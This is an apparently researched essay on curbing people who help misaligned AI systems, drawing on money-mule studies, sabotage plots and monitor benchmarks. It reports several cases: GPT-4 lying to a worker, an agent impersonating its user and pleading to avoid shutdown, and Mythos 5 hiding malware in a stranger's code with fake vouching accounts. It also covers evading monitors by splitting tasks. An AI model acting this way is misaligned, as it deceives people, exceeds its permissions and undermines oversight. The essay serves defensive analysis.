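# Measures aimed at people who help misaligned AI systems

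## Who helps a misaligned AI system, and why aim measures at the helpers?

A misaligned AI system is one that pursues aims its developer and user did not intend. If it also acts outside the control of its developer and whoever operates it, it is a rogue AI. A rogue AI can do a good deal alone, but it needs people for some tasks, such as holding a bank account, signing a lease or carrying a box. A helper is anyone whose action advances the aim of a misaligned AI system, regardless of what that person knows. Banks, online platforms and courts already deal with people who help criminals, and some of their methods might also work on people who help misaligned AI systems.

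Misuse is harm that a person causes by deliberately using an AI system for a harmful end. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, from Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) separate misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent, the user or the AI. (Their definition of misalignment is a little narrower than the one above, since the system must knowingly cause harm.) They also describe a mixed case, in which a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to smuggle out its weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. They expect defences against both misuse and misalignment to be useful there. People disagree about whether the misuse label brings better tools, and the label fits badly when the person has no harmful end in mind.

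### Four kinds of helper

Helpers differ mainly in what they know. An unwitting helper, such as a courier who collects a parcel for a customer she has dealt with only through an app, does not know that the task serves a harmful aim and may not know that an AI set it. A wilfully blind helper suspects something is wrong and avoids finding out, usually for pay, like a student who lets a stranger run payments through his bank account for a monthly fee and never looks at the statements.

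A sympathetic helper knows an AI is asking and wants to assist it, but could still be dissuaded. For example, a man who has talked to a companion chatbot for a year might rent a server to keep it running after it messages him that it will be deleted, but he might also drop the plan after a phone call from his sister. A committed helper knows the AI is acting against its developer or the law, and helps because of that or regardless of it. An example is an engineer who thinks it is wrong to confine AI systems and copies one out of her employer's data centre.

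A helper can move from one kind to another during a job. A worker who takes a task in good faith, begins to have doubts and deliberately avoids asking about them has become wilfully blind. Officials were already considering people who knowingly help AI systems in 2023, when a paper for the UK's AI safety summit, summarised in Gizmodo's *Advanced AI Could Try to Undermine Human Control*, named terrorists and "AI sympathizers" as people who might give an AI the goal of preserving itself.

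### What a person can supply

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes what an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision) gains by hiring someone through a site such as Fiverr or Upwork. The person can drive a car, move objects and meet people face to face. They can also use their five senses for the agent, for example to check whether a delivery of food smells bad.

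Legal standing matters at least as much. Banks open accounts for people, or for companies with people behind them, and a signature on a contract has value because a court can enforce the contract against the signer. An AI system is not a legal person, so it needs someone who is to do these things for it. People's jobs can also give them the authority to approve a payment or a change to a piece of software. This is why *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats the ability to persuade people as a source of great power for an AI system, even one that its operators tightly restrict in other ways.

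The user is often the first person to give an agent something it needs. Krook notes that an agent can hire people through these sites only after somebody has given it card details or a login.

### Two early experiments

Recorded cases are few, and the best documented come from tests and demonstrations. The oldest dates from 2023, when ARC Evals, a research group now called METR, published results on whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could gather resources and copy itself. In one well-known exchange, the model got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that keeps bots out). When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment.

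ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* shows how much of this episode came from the researchers. Their prompt told the model to hire a human. They supplied a TaskRabbit account, a fake name and a debit card with $250, and one of them did the clicking because the model had no browser. When the model planned to pass a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, a researcher replaced that step with a hint that the worker could solve it. The model came up with the lie about eyesight without their help. The worker, who didn't know about the test, asked half-jokingly whether the client was a robot and carried on after the answer. The CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the solution.

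Hannah Fry, a Cambridge mathematician and broadcaster, ran a looser experiment in 2026. She and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis built an agent that named itself Cassandra, or Cass, and gave it access to email, social media and a payment card for about two weeks. According to Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026), the team told Cass to report a pothole. Cass complained to the council and then, unasked, sent a letter to Fry's MP, signed with Fry's real name. That made Fry a front, a real person whose identity someone or something else uses. Cass failed at another errand, buying 50 paperclips, because it couldn't get past anti-bot checks.

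Fry's team then told Cass to sell novelty mugs, and warned that they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass emailed a newspaper's technology editor, said that it was an AI and explained the deadline. The appeal to the editor was Cass's own addition. Because the editor knew that an AI was asking, and why, this was in effect an attempt to recruit a sympathetic helper. Cass sold nothing, but one failed pitch is weak evidence of how someone already attached to the AI would respond to such an appeal.

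### The AI Security Institute incident

The most serious case became public on 4 August 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, disclosed that agents in one of its tests had acted against real people. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge in simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had left internet access open and disabled the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work to measure the most the models could do. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

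The worst run lasted 34.5 hours, according to Gooding's *UK Cyber Test*. Mythos 5 searched the public web for terms from the fictional network and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. By coincidence, one developer's email address used a domain that the agent had already seen in records inside the test, as SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) explains. The agent wrongly concluded that it could get into the target system by putting malware in this developer's software, a network scanner called myNetwork on the code-sharing site GitHub. Changes to myNetwork needed approval from its maintainer, the person who looks after the code, so the agent opened an account under the name miraholt31 and submitted a plausible bug fix with a malware downloader hidden inside.

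Sinan Can Demir, a student in Texas looking for projects for his portfolio, spotted the hidden code and posted a warning. The agent insisted the change was harmless, altered the code and said the malware was left over from private testing. It also opened a second account as Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany who had independently reviewed the change and wanted it accepted, and timed the comments to make the two accounts look unrelated. It sent five file transfers under invented names. Two carried malware, and the other three urged the maintainer to approve and release the change.

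Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The maintainer rejected the change, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Demir thought his opponent was a human hacker until AISI contacted him. The maintainer would have become an unwitting helper by approving the change. AISI had told the agent to solve the challenge, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. A faulty prompt had put the intended way in off limits, which may have led the agent to look elsewhere, though in some runs agents went out of bounds even when they had the instructions they needed. It is unclear whether the agent recognized that it was dealing with real people. SC Media reports that in its reasoning output, the agent sometimes treated the setting as the real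 world and sometimes as part of the test.

Outside experts read the incident differently. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, that talk of "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident, because the system hacked after people asked it to. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety group Apollo Research, was more struck that agents from several developers kept choosing routes their operators had not authorised. These readings are compatible, because AISI set the overall aim but did not come up with the plan to put malware into a stranger's program. AISI also had no live monitoring that could have stopped the plan. These facts are enough to make the agent misaligned and, until AISI shut it down, rogue.

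### The case for acting on helpers

The authorities can find, question and punish a person who helps a misaligned AI system. Krook points out that the AI system itself has no legal personhood and in law no mind that could be guilty, so a court cannot punish it. A helper can also tell investigators who paid, through which account, and what the messages said. The prospect of being questioned may deter some people, at least those who suspect what they are part of.

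A plan that depends on people can also fail at more points. Gooding compares the AISI case, in which the agent needed one person's consent on GitHub and didn't get it, with a separate test at Anthropic. In that test, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, the public library of Python software. Nobody had to approve the package, and it ran on 15 real systems before PyPI took it down.

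*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) notes that attackers who needed someone physically present used to have to recruit through dark-web forums, encrypted chats or personal contacts, which limited the scale and speed of their operations. Marketplaces where AI agents hire people directly, such as RentAHuman, remove much of the effort of recruiting, and measures aimed at helpers could restore some of it.

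Tools for this already exist, especially in finance. In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a firm verifies a customer's identity, typically against an identity document. The firm then monitors the account, more closely if it considers the customer a higher risk. When a bank or other firm suspects crime, it must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with the authorities. It does not have to prove anything, and it usually may not tell the customer. Both tools apply to the account holder whether the orders come from a criminal or from an AI system, so nobody has to detect the AI first.

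### The case against relying on it

A capable AI system may not need human help. The PyPI package spread because automated scanners installed it. In 2023, researchers had GPT-4 hire a person to open a single account. In 2026, Mythos 5 created email addresses and several GitHub accounts by itself, and when GitHub suspended one, it posed as a human to file an appeal. Other plans might need only one person, if that person is an engineer with access to the model's weights, and a deterrent that works on nearly everyone would still leave those plans possible.

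Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the common failure in the recent incidents was a lack of monitoring, and that the people who create agents and give them tasks must take responsibility for what the agents do. A courier or gig worker has far less control over an agent than its developer or operator does. Measures aimed at helpers take effect only after the developer's and operator's safeguards have failed, and are a poor substitute for them.

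A misaligned agent can also replace people who refuse by asking others. Suppose 99 people in 100 would refuse a request, and each decides independently. An agent that writes to 300 people still has about a 95 per cent chance of at least one yes (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and sending the messages takes it very little effort. If a public campaign raised the refusal rate to 999 in 1,000, the agent could restore its odds by writing to 3,000 people.

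The same arithmetic can also help defenders. If one in 100 of the people approached reports it, 300 approaches give the same 95 per cent chance of at least one report. A report may expose the whole operation, whereas a refusal loses the agent only one candidate. Much depends on where the report goes. Demir posted his warning on the project's message board, which was enough to protect myNetwork. AISI found the run separately, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through the Tor anonymity network.

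## What do money mules show about people who help without knowing?

A money mule moves criminal money through their own account, knowingly or not. Mules are the best-documented parallel to people who unknowingly help an AI system. Many of them do a small, dull task for a stranger who has given them a false reason for it. Banks and police have tried for years to find and deter mules, so there is some evidence about which measures have an effect.

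### From recruitment to the frozen account

A fraudster needs a bank account that can't be traced to him. A recruiter finds someone who has one, through a job advert, a social media post or a mutual friend, and offers an innocent reason for using it. The account holder, known as the mule, either makes transfers on instruction or hands over the login. The fraudster then tricks a victim into paying money into the account. Whoever controls the account sends the money to another bank, buys cryptocurrency with it or withdraws it as cash. When the victim complains, the banks trace the payment to the mule's account and freeze it.

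Money usually leaves a mule account within a day of arriving. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the defence and security think tank RUSI, examines £7.2 million that left known mule accounts at Lloyds Bank over eight weeks in 2024. Nearly 28 per cent of the money paid into the accounts left within 15 minutes, and another 25 per cent within the hour. After a day, less than 15 per cent remained. About 60 per cent of the accounts were more than a year old, so most had existed long before the bank identified them as mule accounts. The figures come from a single bank, which also funded the research.

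Police reach the mule first because the victim's bank statement leads to an account in the mule's name. They may know the recruiter only by a nickname in a messaging app. Europol, the EU's police agency, runs a regular operation with national police forces and banks to find mules and their recruiters. In 2023 it identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter, according to the European Banking Federation's *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*. In 2021 the ratio was 57 to one, based on figures from the European Banking Federation (2021).

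Investigators do sometimes get further. In April 2025 Eurojust (2025), the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, announced action against 20 suspects in Romania and the UK over a network that had recruited hundreds of mules. Spanish police broke up a larger group in July 2026 and made four arrests. The group had taken €140 million from its victims and used 67 outside mules and at least 800 bank accounts, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). The investigation began with signs of money laundering at 19 companies, which suggests that investigators can learn more from patterns across many accounts than from any one mule.

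### How much the mules knew

*Lived experiences of money muling* (Jeffreson, Pickles and colleagues, 2026), a study by the polling firm Ipsos for the UK Home Office, gives the best account of what mules think they are doing. It uses an FBI scale that runs from "unwitting" mules, who do not know that they are doing anything illegal, through "witting" mules, who resemble wilfully blind helpers, to "complicit" mules, who know that what they are doing is illegal.

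The researchers contacted 159 people and interviewed nine former mules, all unwitting. They excluded anyone who was still moving money or facing prosecution, which probably removed many people who had known more. We can therefore learn a lot from the interviews about people who were fooled, but very little about people who chose not to ask questions.

Recruiters told these nine people ordinary stories. "Linda" (the researchers changed the names) had a phone interview for a translating job and got a contract at £10 an hour. She received real articles to translate, along with "client payments" of £50 to £60, which she forwarded to her manager after taking a 3 per cent commission. "Andrea", a legal advisor, let a colleague who said he had bank trouble send £300,000 through her account, and turned down his offer of payment because she saw the transfer as a favour. "Harry" answered a Snapchat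 post by a rapper he had followed for years, opened a new bank account and gave a stranger access to it for a promised £1,000 to £2,000.

Harry knew that he was renting out a bank account but not that this was a crime, whereas Linda misunderstood the whole job. Harry's mistake is common. In a 2024 poll of 2,233 people in the UK, only 37 per cent recognised that it is illegal to give an organisation access to your account for £5,000 plus commission, and almost as many thought it legal. Telling people the law could correct that mistake, but it would have helped Linda less, because she thought she was handling her employer's income.

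Unwitting mules usually became suspicious when a detail did not fit the story they had been told. "Josh", who thought he had a job distributing stock, began to doubt it when money arrived but no goods did. "Rachel" was at her bank on other business when staff noticed that a payment supposedly from her former colleague had come from someone else's account. Linda realised what was happening after six days, while filling in the Ipsos survey about money muling. Andrea suspected nothing until her bank froze the account and the police called.

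Several people had doubts but carried on. Recruiters contacted them daily, and the first transfer often came within hours of the agreement. One mule said this left no chance to sit back and think. Others accepted reassurance. When "Kathryn", who thought she worked in digital marketing, grew uneasy, her recruiter added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees who said they had been doing the job for years. (Mythos 5 used the same trick in the AISI incident, when it invented a second engineer to vouch for its code.) Kathryn also ignored her bank's warning about a risky investment because she believed she had a job, not an investment. Some recruiters turned to threats, and Josh's reminded him that they knew where he lived.

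Talking to someone outside the scam often helped mules realize that something was wrong. Josh was at the post office, filling in the form to send the money abroad, when he asked his parents for advice, and they told him to stop. Linda talked to her husband before she looked for help. Others never had to decide whether to stop, because the recruiter went quiet after one or a few transfers.

Ipsos also surveyed 99 people who said they had moved money for others or given others access to their accounts or cards. They described 251 such activities, and in 80 per cent the request came from a friend, relative or romantic partner, including friends and partners known only online. But the survey included only people who had said they would consider this kind of arrangement, and it did not establish that the money was criminal. Some of the 99 may have done a friend a lawful favour, which could partly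 explain why 30 per cent reported no consequences.

### Three advertisements on Instagram

Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt, in *Understanding cybercrime involvement*, tested how many people would take up a mule recruiter's offer, which interviews with former mules cannot show. They posted imitation recruitment ads to Dutch Instagram users aged 18 to 25. All three ads asked "Earn money with your bankcard?" and told the reader to click, but each had one different line. The first promised a few thousand euros soon, the second said others had done it before, and the third said it was completely legal.

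Each of the three ads ran in Instagram's main feed and in Stories, its short-lived posts, which made six combinations. Instagram does not let researchers assign users at random, so the team randomly assigned postcode areas to the combinations, which is why they call the study a quasi-experiment. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the ad was part of an awareness campaign.

The researchers ran the ads twice, for 19 days each time, in December 2021 and February 2022. In the first campaign, they set Instagram's advertising system to show the ads to as many people as possible, once each. In the second, they set it to get as many clicks as possible, and it could show an ad to the same person repeatedly.

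| | First campaign (for reach) | Second campaign (for clicks) |
|---|---|---|
| Users reached | 55,160 | 37,803 |
| Users who clicked | 136 (0.25%) | 770 (2.04%) |
| "You will soon have a few thousand" | 0.30% | 2.36% |
| "It is completely legal" | 0.27% | 2.14% |
| "Others did it before you" | 0.16% | 1.63% |

The best result, 2.93 per cent, came from the promise of money in Stories during the second campaign. The promise of money and the claim of legality did about equally well, and both clearly beat the line about other people. The researchers note that the success of the legality claim suggests many young people do not know the law. The claim would also appeal to people who have doubts and want an excuse to put them aside, and we can't distinguish the two groups from clicks alone.

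Clicking on an ad is also a much smaller step than handing over a bank card. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity, and a real recruiter would still have to persuade each person who clicked. Nobody followed them up, so 3 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the response to these ads than an estimate of how many people would become mules.

The difference between the campaigns may matter more than which ad was shown. Users in the second campaign were about eight times as likely to click. They saw an ad 4.3 times on average, compared with once in the first campaign, and each showing was about twice as likely to lead to a click. Repetition and better targeting both seem to have helped, though the campaigns ran at different times and the study was not designed to separate the two effects. The second campaign cost about €6 per click, half as much as the first.

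Much recruitment still happens face to face. For a doctoral thesis, Bekkers went on to survey more than 3,000 young people and study 15 completed police investigations. According to VU Amsterdam's *How youth become money mules* (2025), he found that recruiters also approach young people in schoolyards and metro stations, and that personal contacts remain essential to the networks. The best figures on the share of people who get such offers are British. In a 2024 random-sample poll, 10 per cent of recent victims of fraud or cybercrime said someone had directly asked them to receive money into their account, compared with 4 per cent of other people. Jeffreson and colleagues, who report the poll, do not say how many agreed.

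### What banks and police do about mules

Banks watch for signs that an account is being used by a mule, such as money that arrives from a stranger and leaves within minutes. A bank that suspects a customer can freeze the account, ask for an explanation and close it. In the UK it can also record the case in the National Fraud Database, which the non-profit Cifas runs for nearly 800 members, including banks, insurers and phone companies. Other members can see the record and may refuse the person an account or a loan. The effects are sometimes severe for people who were themselves deceived.

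Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that unwitting mules tend to answer questions and hand over screenshots of their chats with the recruiter, while those who seem to have known go silent or keep changing their story. The researchers interviewed only two people from banks, and a bank may well treat silence as evidence that a mule knew. Still, a person who has been fooled has good reason to cooperate.

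Police responses range from a warning to an arrest. British police can send a first-time mule a "cease and desist" notice, warning that they know about the transfers and may prosecute if the mule continues. American authorities send letters for the same purpose. The US Justice Department reported action against more than 3,000 mules in its 2024 campaign, and CyberInsider puts the number of warning letters at 2,970, so prosecutions were a small part of the total. British officers speak well of the notices, but Jeffreson and colleagues point out that nobody has properly evaluated them.

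There is no good evidence that all this has reduced the number of mules. The European operation identified 4,031 in 2020, according to the European Banking Federation's *422 arrested and 4,031 money mules identified in global crackdown* (2020). The count rose to 18,351 in 2021 and fell to 8,755 in 2022, although arrests rose that year, according to the federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022). The count rose again in 2023. These swings probably depend more on how many banks and police forces took part, and how hard they looked, than on how many mules there were.

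British figures have the same problem. Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports that Cifas members filed more than 13,000 mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69 per cent more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57 per cent of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* attributes part of the rise to better detection and to a filing category for mules introduced in 2025, in which Cifas recorded over 22,000 cases that year. If the two counts cover the same kind of case, most of the 2025 filings came in the second half of the year and the total has since levelled off. That would look more like a change in filing habits than a sudden wave of recruitment.

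Stricter controls at one bank can also push the money elsewhere. Westmore and Owen cite figures for 2023 from the UK's payments regulator showing that a group of smaller payment firms handled just over 8 per cent of instant bank transfers but received 53 per cent of the fraudulent ones. They also expect criminals to use debit cards more as banks tighten their checks on transfers. A measure can therefore work well for the bank that adopts it but leave the number of mules unchanged.

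### How far the comparison with AI holds

A rogue AI would need mules to move stolen money, and nearly everything above would apply to them. A current AI agent could do all that Linda's employer did: post a job, interview her by phone, issue a contract, supply documents to translate and send instructions about payments. The bank would see the same transfers and could freeze the same account. Linda would have the same messages to show, though she and the bank might not realise that an AI had written them.

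Money mules are a weaker comparison for people whose errands don't involve moving money. A bank can see each payment a mule handles, when it was made and the accounts at either end. Someone who collects a parcel, photographs a building or signs a lease may leave only a chat history and a receipt for an ordinary wage, so a bank's monitoring would find nothing unusual. Anyone else would have to rely on records held by gig platforms, landlords and delivery firms, which nobody currently combines the way Cifas combines reports from banks.

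Mule work also always involves criminal money, often taken from a victim whose complaint starts the investigation. A misaligned AI system might instead pay its helpers from its operator's budget or from money it earned lawfully. Nobody may then complain until the larger plan does damage, and the helper may never be noticed, whereas in a fraud case the police would reach the mule first. It is also harder to give an AI system's helpers a simple rule. "Don't move other people's money through your account" rules out most mule work and barely inconveniences honest people, but nobody could reasonably tell couriers to stop collecting parcels for strangers.

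AI would change recruitment as well. The Dutch researchers bought 770 clicks for less than €5,000, so attracting interest is already cheap. Most of the effort goes into the conversation that follows, where the recruiter sends daily messages and answers each doubt. A human recruiter can keep that up with a limited number of people, but an AI agent could do it with thousands at once and learn which stories persuade which people.

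An AI system could also be more patient than human recruiters, who rush people partly because stolen money has to move before the victim notices. A system that only needs a server rented next spring has no such deadline, and could spend months as a pleasant, undemanding employer before asking for anything odd. That would remove the rush, which is one of the warning signs mules remember. But a slow approach also gives the person time to mention the job to a partner or parent, and conversations like that stopped Josh and Linda.

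Trust is the strongest reason to doubt that an AI would recruit much better than people do. In the Ipsos survey, only 10 per cent of the requests came from someone the mule did not already know. An AI with no existing relationships would be at a real disadvantage if most of the trusted recruiters were friends and relatives whom people met in person, but it could build the same kind of relationship if many of them were online friends. The survey put both in the same category, so its results don't show which was more common. An AI might also recruit one well-connected person whom others already trust. "Claire", another of the nine, sent on two or three payments of about £15,000 for a man she had never met, because a friend had introduced him.

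## Can a dangerous project be recognised when it is split into harmless tasks?

Task splitting means dividing a project among workers so that its purpose becomes clear only when someone looks at the tasks together. A bank can find a money mule by looking closely at one account, because the mule's task is itself a crime. An AI system that hires people for other work may never need to give anyone a task that is unlawful on its own.

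Suppose some former pupils are planning a surprise party for a retiring teacher, and hire people through several apps to prepare it. One worker collects a cake, another asks the school caretaker whether the hall is free on Friday, a third photographs the side entrance, and a fourth phones the teacher's husband to find out when she gets home. A driver will take her to the hall at six. The worker with the cake might guess there is a party, but the one who made the phone call might think she is helping a stalker. Anyone who saw all five tasks would understand them and stop worrying about the call. Reviewing tasks one at a time can therefore raise an alarm about a harmless project as well as miss a harmful one.

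The companies involved know little more than the workers, because the delivery firm has a record only of the cake and the taxi firm only of the car. The requester, who posts and pays for the tasks, is the only one with the whole list. On marketplaces such as RentAHuman, the requester may be an AI agent.

### The chance that a worker notices

Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people each do one task and each has a 2 per cent chance of becoming suspicious. If their suspicions are independent, the chance that nobody becomes suspicious is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent.

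A suspicious worker also has to tell someone. If half of them do, the chance of at least one report falls to 18 per cent. A lone report that a customer wanted a photograph of a door gives a platform little to act on, because people doing harmless jobs send in similar reports. Two reports about the same project would be much harder to dismiss, but the chance that two or more of the 20 workers become suspicious is only 6 per cent. If the requester spreads the tasks evenly over five platforms that don't share information, the chance that at least one of them has two or more suspicious workers is about 1 per cent.

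These figures assume that each worker becomes suspicious independently. In practice, people on the same project often hear similar explanations from the same source, so they tend to be fooled or alerted together. Suppose the cover story convinces everyone four times in five, but is otherwise weak enough that each worker has a 10 per cent chance of becoming suspicious. The average is still 2 per cent per worker, but the chance that anyone becomes suspicious drops from 33 to 18 per cent, while the chance that two or more do rises from 6 to 12 per cent. Shared cover stories therefore make it more likely that nobody notices, but they also make it more useful to link the reports that do come in.

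The calculation also gives every task the same odds, though a task near the end of a project will often reveal more than one near the start. It leaves out what people learn during the project. A requester who gets an awkward question can change the story for the next worker, and workers who know each other can compare jobs.

### What people knew in real plots

On 13 February 2017, Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, died after an attack with the nerve agent VX at Kuala Lumpur airport. Malaysian prosecutors accused two young women, Siti Aisyah from Indonesia and Doan Thi Huong from Vietnam, of smearing it on his face. Euronews (2019) reported that both women said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a TV show. Four North Korean suspects left the country the same morning, so the two women were the only suspects in custody.

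No court ruled on whether the women were telling the truth. Prosecutors dropped the murder charge against Aisyah after two years without giving a reason, but this was not an acquittal, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. The evidence against Huong was stronger, because cameras had filmed her washing her hands afterwards. She pleaded guilty to causing hurt with a dangerous weapon and was sentenced to three years and four months, including time already served, according to DW's *Kim Jong Nam murder trial* (2019).

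If the women's account is true, the plot depended more on a false story than on task splitting. They carried out the fatal act themselves but misunderstood what it was, so criminal law would call them innocent agents. Someone who watched the whole scene might also have taken it for a prank.

Russia's recent operations in Europe offer more examples. European countries expelled many Russian agents after Russia invaded Ukraine, and *Students recruited via Telegram, amateur saboteurs and hitmen* (Sahuquillo, 2026) describes how Russia now outsources work to amateurs, some of whom it finds through the messaging app Telegram.

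A case in Stuttgart comes closest to task splitting. Three Ukrainians were involved in sending two parcels of spare car parts and GPS trackers from Germany to Ukraine through an ordinary parcel service. The court found that a Russian state body had initiated the shipments to look for ways to commit sabotage later, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*. In August 2026 it convicted one man, who had organised the shipments for an acquaintance from Russian-occupied Mariupol, of acting as an agent for the purposes of sabotage. It sentenced him to a year and three months, which he had already served awaiting trial. The court's spokesperson said it took into account that he had acted long before any sabotage. The court acquitted the other two because there was too little evidence that they knew about the plot.

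A parcel clerk would have had no reason to stop either package. The investigators had the parcels, the trackers and the senders, and still could not prove what two of the three men knew. Prosecution works poorly against people who do one small part of a project, and it is hard on those who really did not know. A lawyer for one of the acquitted men said the trial would probably ruin his client's future in Ukraine.

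People further down the chain knew much more in the London case. On 20 March 2024, arsonists set fire to a warehouse in Leyton that held humanitarian aid and Starlink satellite equipment for Ukraine. The Wagner Group, mercenaries close to the Russian state, had recruited Dylan Earl. He enlisted Jake Reeves, who recruited three men to carry out the attack, according to 6KBW's *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*. The Crown Prosecution Service's *How the CPS used new National Security Act legislation* reports that Earl and Reeves pleaded guilty to aggravated arson and national security offences. In October 2025 a judge jailed six men, giving Earl 17 years and Reeves 12, according to the BBC's *Men jailed over arson attack for Russia on Ukrainian business in London*.

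In Counter Terrorism Policing's *Group convicted after Russian-ordered arson attack in London*, a police commander says Earl and Reeves "willingly acted as hostile agents". The men they hired to set fire to a warehouse did not need to know about Russia's involvement, but they would have known that arson was a crime. Splitting up a project can hide who wants it done and why, but if one step is plainly a crime, whoever carries it out will usually know that. The requester then has to find someone who is willing to commit a crime, and that person may tell others about it. A misaligned AI system that is only trying to get more computing power might not need any step that is plainly a crime.

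Some participants are closer to traditional spies than to hired strangers. In July 2026 a Polish court found a Russian activist and his wife guilty of spying for Russia's FSB security service and taking part in a parcel bomb plot, as The Moscow Times' *Polish Court Jails Russian Activist and Wife for Spying for FSB* (2026) reports. Better checks on gig work would do little to stop people like them.

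### How well monitors detect split requests

AI companies face a similar problem, because users can split a harmful request into several that look harmless. Researchers test whether monitors, separate AI systems that read the exchanges and flag harmful ones, can catch this. The results are the best available measure of how much it helps to judge the requests together.

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on 582 harmful projects and 583 harmless ones, each split into pieces within a single conversation. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, studied projects that one user spread over separate conversations. Their monitor has a checklist of the components of each known kind of attack. It permanently ticks off the components the AI has supplied to a user, and flags the user when enough components of one attack are ticked.

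*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest version of this problem, in which an attacker divides a cyberattack among many accounts. The monitor groups requests with similar content, whoever sent them. When suspicious signs build up in a group, it passes the group to a second AI model for review.

| | Where the pieces were | Caught when judged separately | Caught when judged together |
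|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | One conversation | 78.4% | 95.6% |
| Isak and Dressman | One account, several conversations | 44.6% | 75.0% |
| Brown and colleagues | Many accounts | 55% | 65.8% |

Judging the pieces together helped in every study. The rows are not directly comparable because the studies used different attacks and tolerated different numbers of false alarms. Pramod and colleagues allowed their monitors to flag up to 10 per cent of harmless projects, while Brown and colleagues' figures come with wrongful refusals in about 1.5 per cent of harmless conversations. The 78 per cent in the first row is surprisingly high for a monitor that looks at one message at a time. One likely reason is that many of the projects included a plainly harmful step well before the end.

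Even monitors that detected most harmful projects often flagged them at the wrong time. Pramod and colleagues checked whether a monitor's first flag came after the first harmful step but before the project was complete. The best monitor on this measure flagged about half of the harmful projects in that window, while the one that caught 95.6 per cent of harmful projects flagged only 17 per cent in time. Most of the badly timed flags came too early, often during preparation that did no direct harm, when a platform would have little to justify blocking a customer.

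Large amounts of harmless traffic make detection harder. When Brown and colleagues mixed in ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, their monitor caught 81 to 87 per cent of attacks and wrongly refused about 2 to 3 per cent of harmless conversations. With a hundred for each harmful one, it could still catch 85 per cent of attacks, but then it wrongly refused 4.3 per cent of harmless conversations. On a real gig platform, harmful tasks would probably be far rarer than one in a hundred.

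At least one dangerous project split in this way has been recognised outside the laboratory. Brown and colleagues describe a campaign in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. It had all the sessions on its own systems and could read both the requests and the replies. A gig platform, however, might have only two lines of description and a photograph of a door, and would not know about work the requester had placed elsewhere.

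The most complete record of a split project may be the AI agent's own. If a misaligned agent runs on its developer's servers, a monitor there could read all 20 sets of instructions without anyone having to collect them from the platforms. Linking tasks from the outside is most valuable when a rogue AI runs on computers outside its developer's control, because the developer then has no such record.

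### What competing firms would have to share

An outsider can check only a few things that tasks might have in common, such as the requester, the source of payment or the destination. In the party example, the requester could use a different account for each task, but the cake, the car and the teacher would still end up at the school hall on Friday evening.

Linking tasks by who requested them works best when one person or agent does all the hiring. *By Day, He Taught Salsa in Russia*, an article from the Ukrainian state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, reports that a dance instructor in Russia recruited at least a dozen saboteurs in four EU countries in 2024. If that is right, police in any one country might have seen only a few unconnected amateurs, but the recruits' phones would have led to the same man. An AI agent could be harder to trace because it can use a different name with every worker.

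Payments can connect tasks even when they are requested under different names. Isak and Dressman tested their monitor only on users who kept to one account, and suggest linking accounts through payment details, device data and internet addresses, which are harder to vary between accounts. A requester could still break the payment link by using several fronts, each with its own bank account. Destinations are harder to disguise when a project needs people or goods in one place, but they help connect tasks only if the place is quiet. Two dozen unrelated errands would stand out at a remote barn but not at a hospital.

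To link tasks across companies, a gig platform, a delivery firm and a payment company would have to share at least an identifier for the requester, the paying account, and the place and time of each task. They would also need a way to see the task descriptions once several records matched, because a match alone does not reveal a purpose. They could compare coded identifiers, so that no firm could simply read another's customer list, and disclose the details only after a match. Somebody would still have to run the comparison and decide which matches a person should review.

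Banks that report money mules to Cifas already share information with competitors, but they do so after finding grounds to suspect a particular customer. Task linking would require firms to share records of customers whom nobody suspects yet, since each task looks harmless until someone compares it with the others. A firm would give its rivals clues about who its customers are and what they buy, to catch projects that may never have used its own service. Few firms are likely to do this without a legal duty or protection from lawsuits.

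A more modest arrangement would share only the tasks that workers or platforms had already found odd. It would expose far fewer people but miss most split projects. On the figures above, two or more of the 20 workers become suspicious only 6 per cent of the time, so there would rarely be two odd tasks to compare.

### Asking what a task is for

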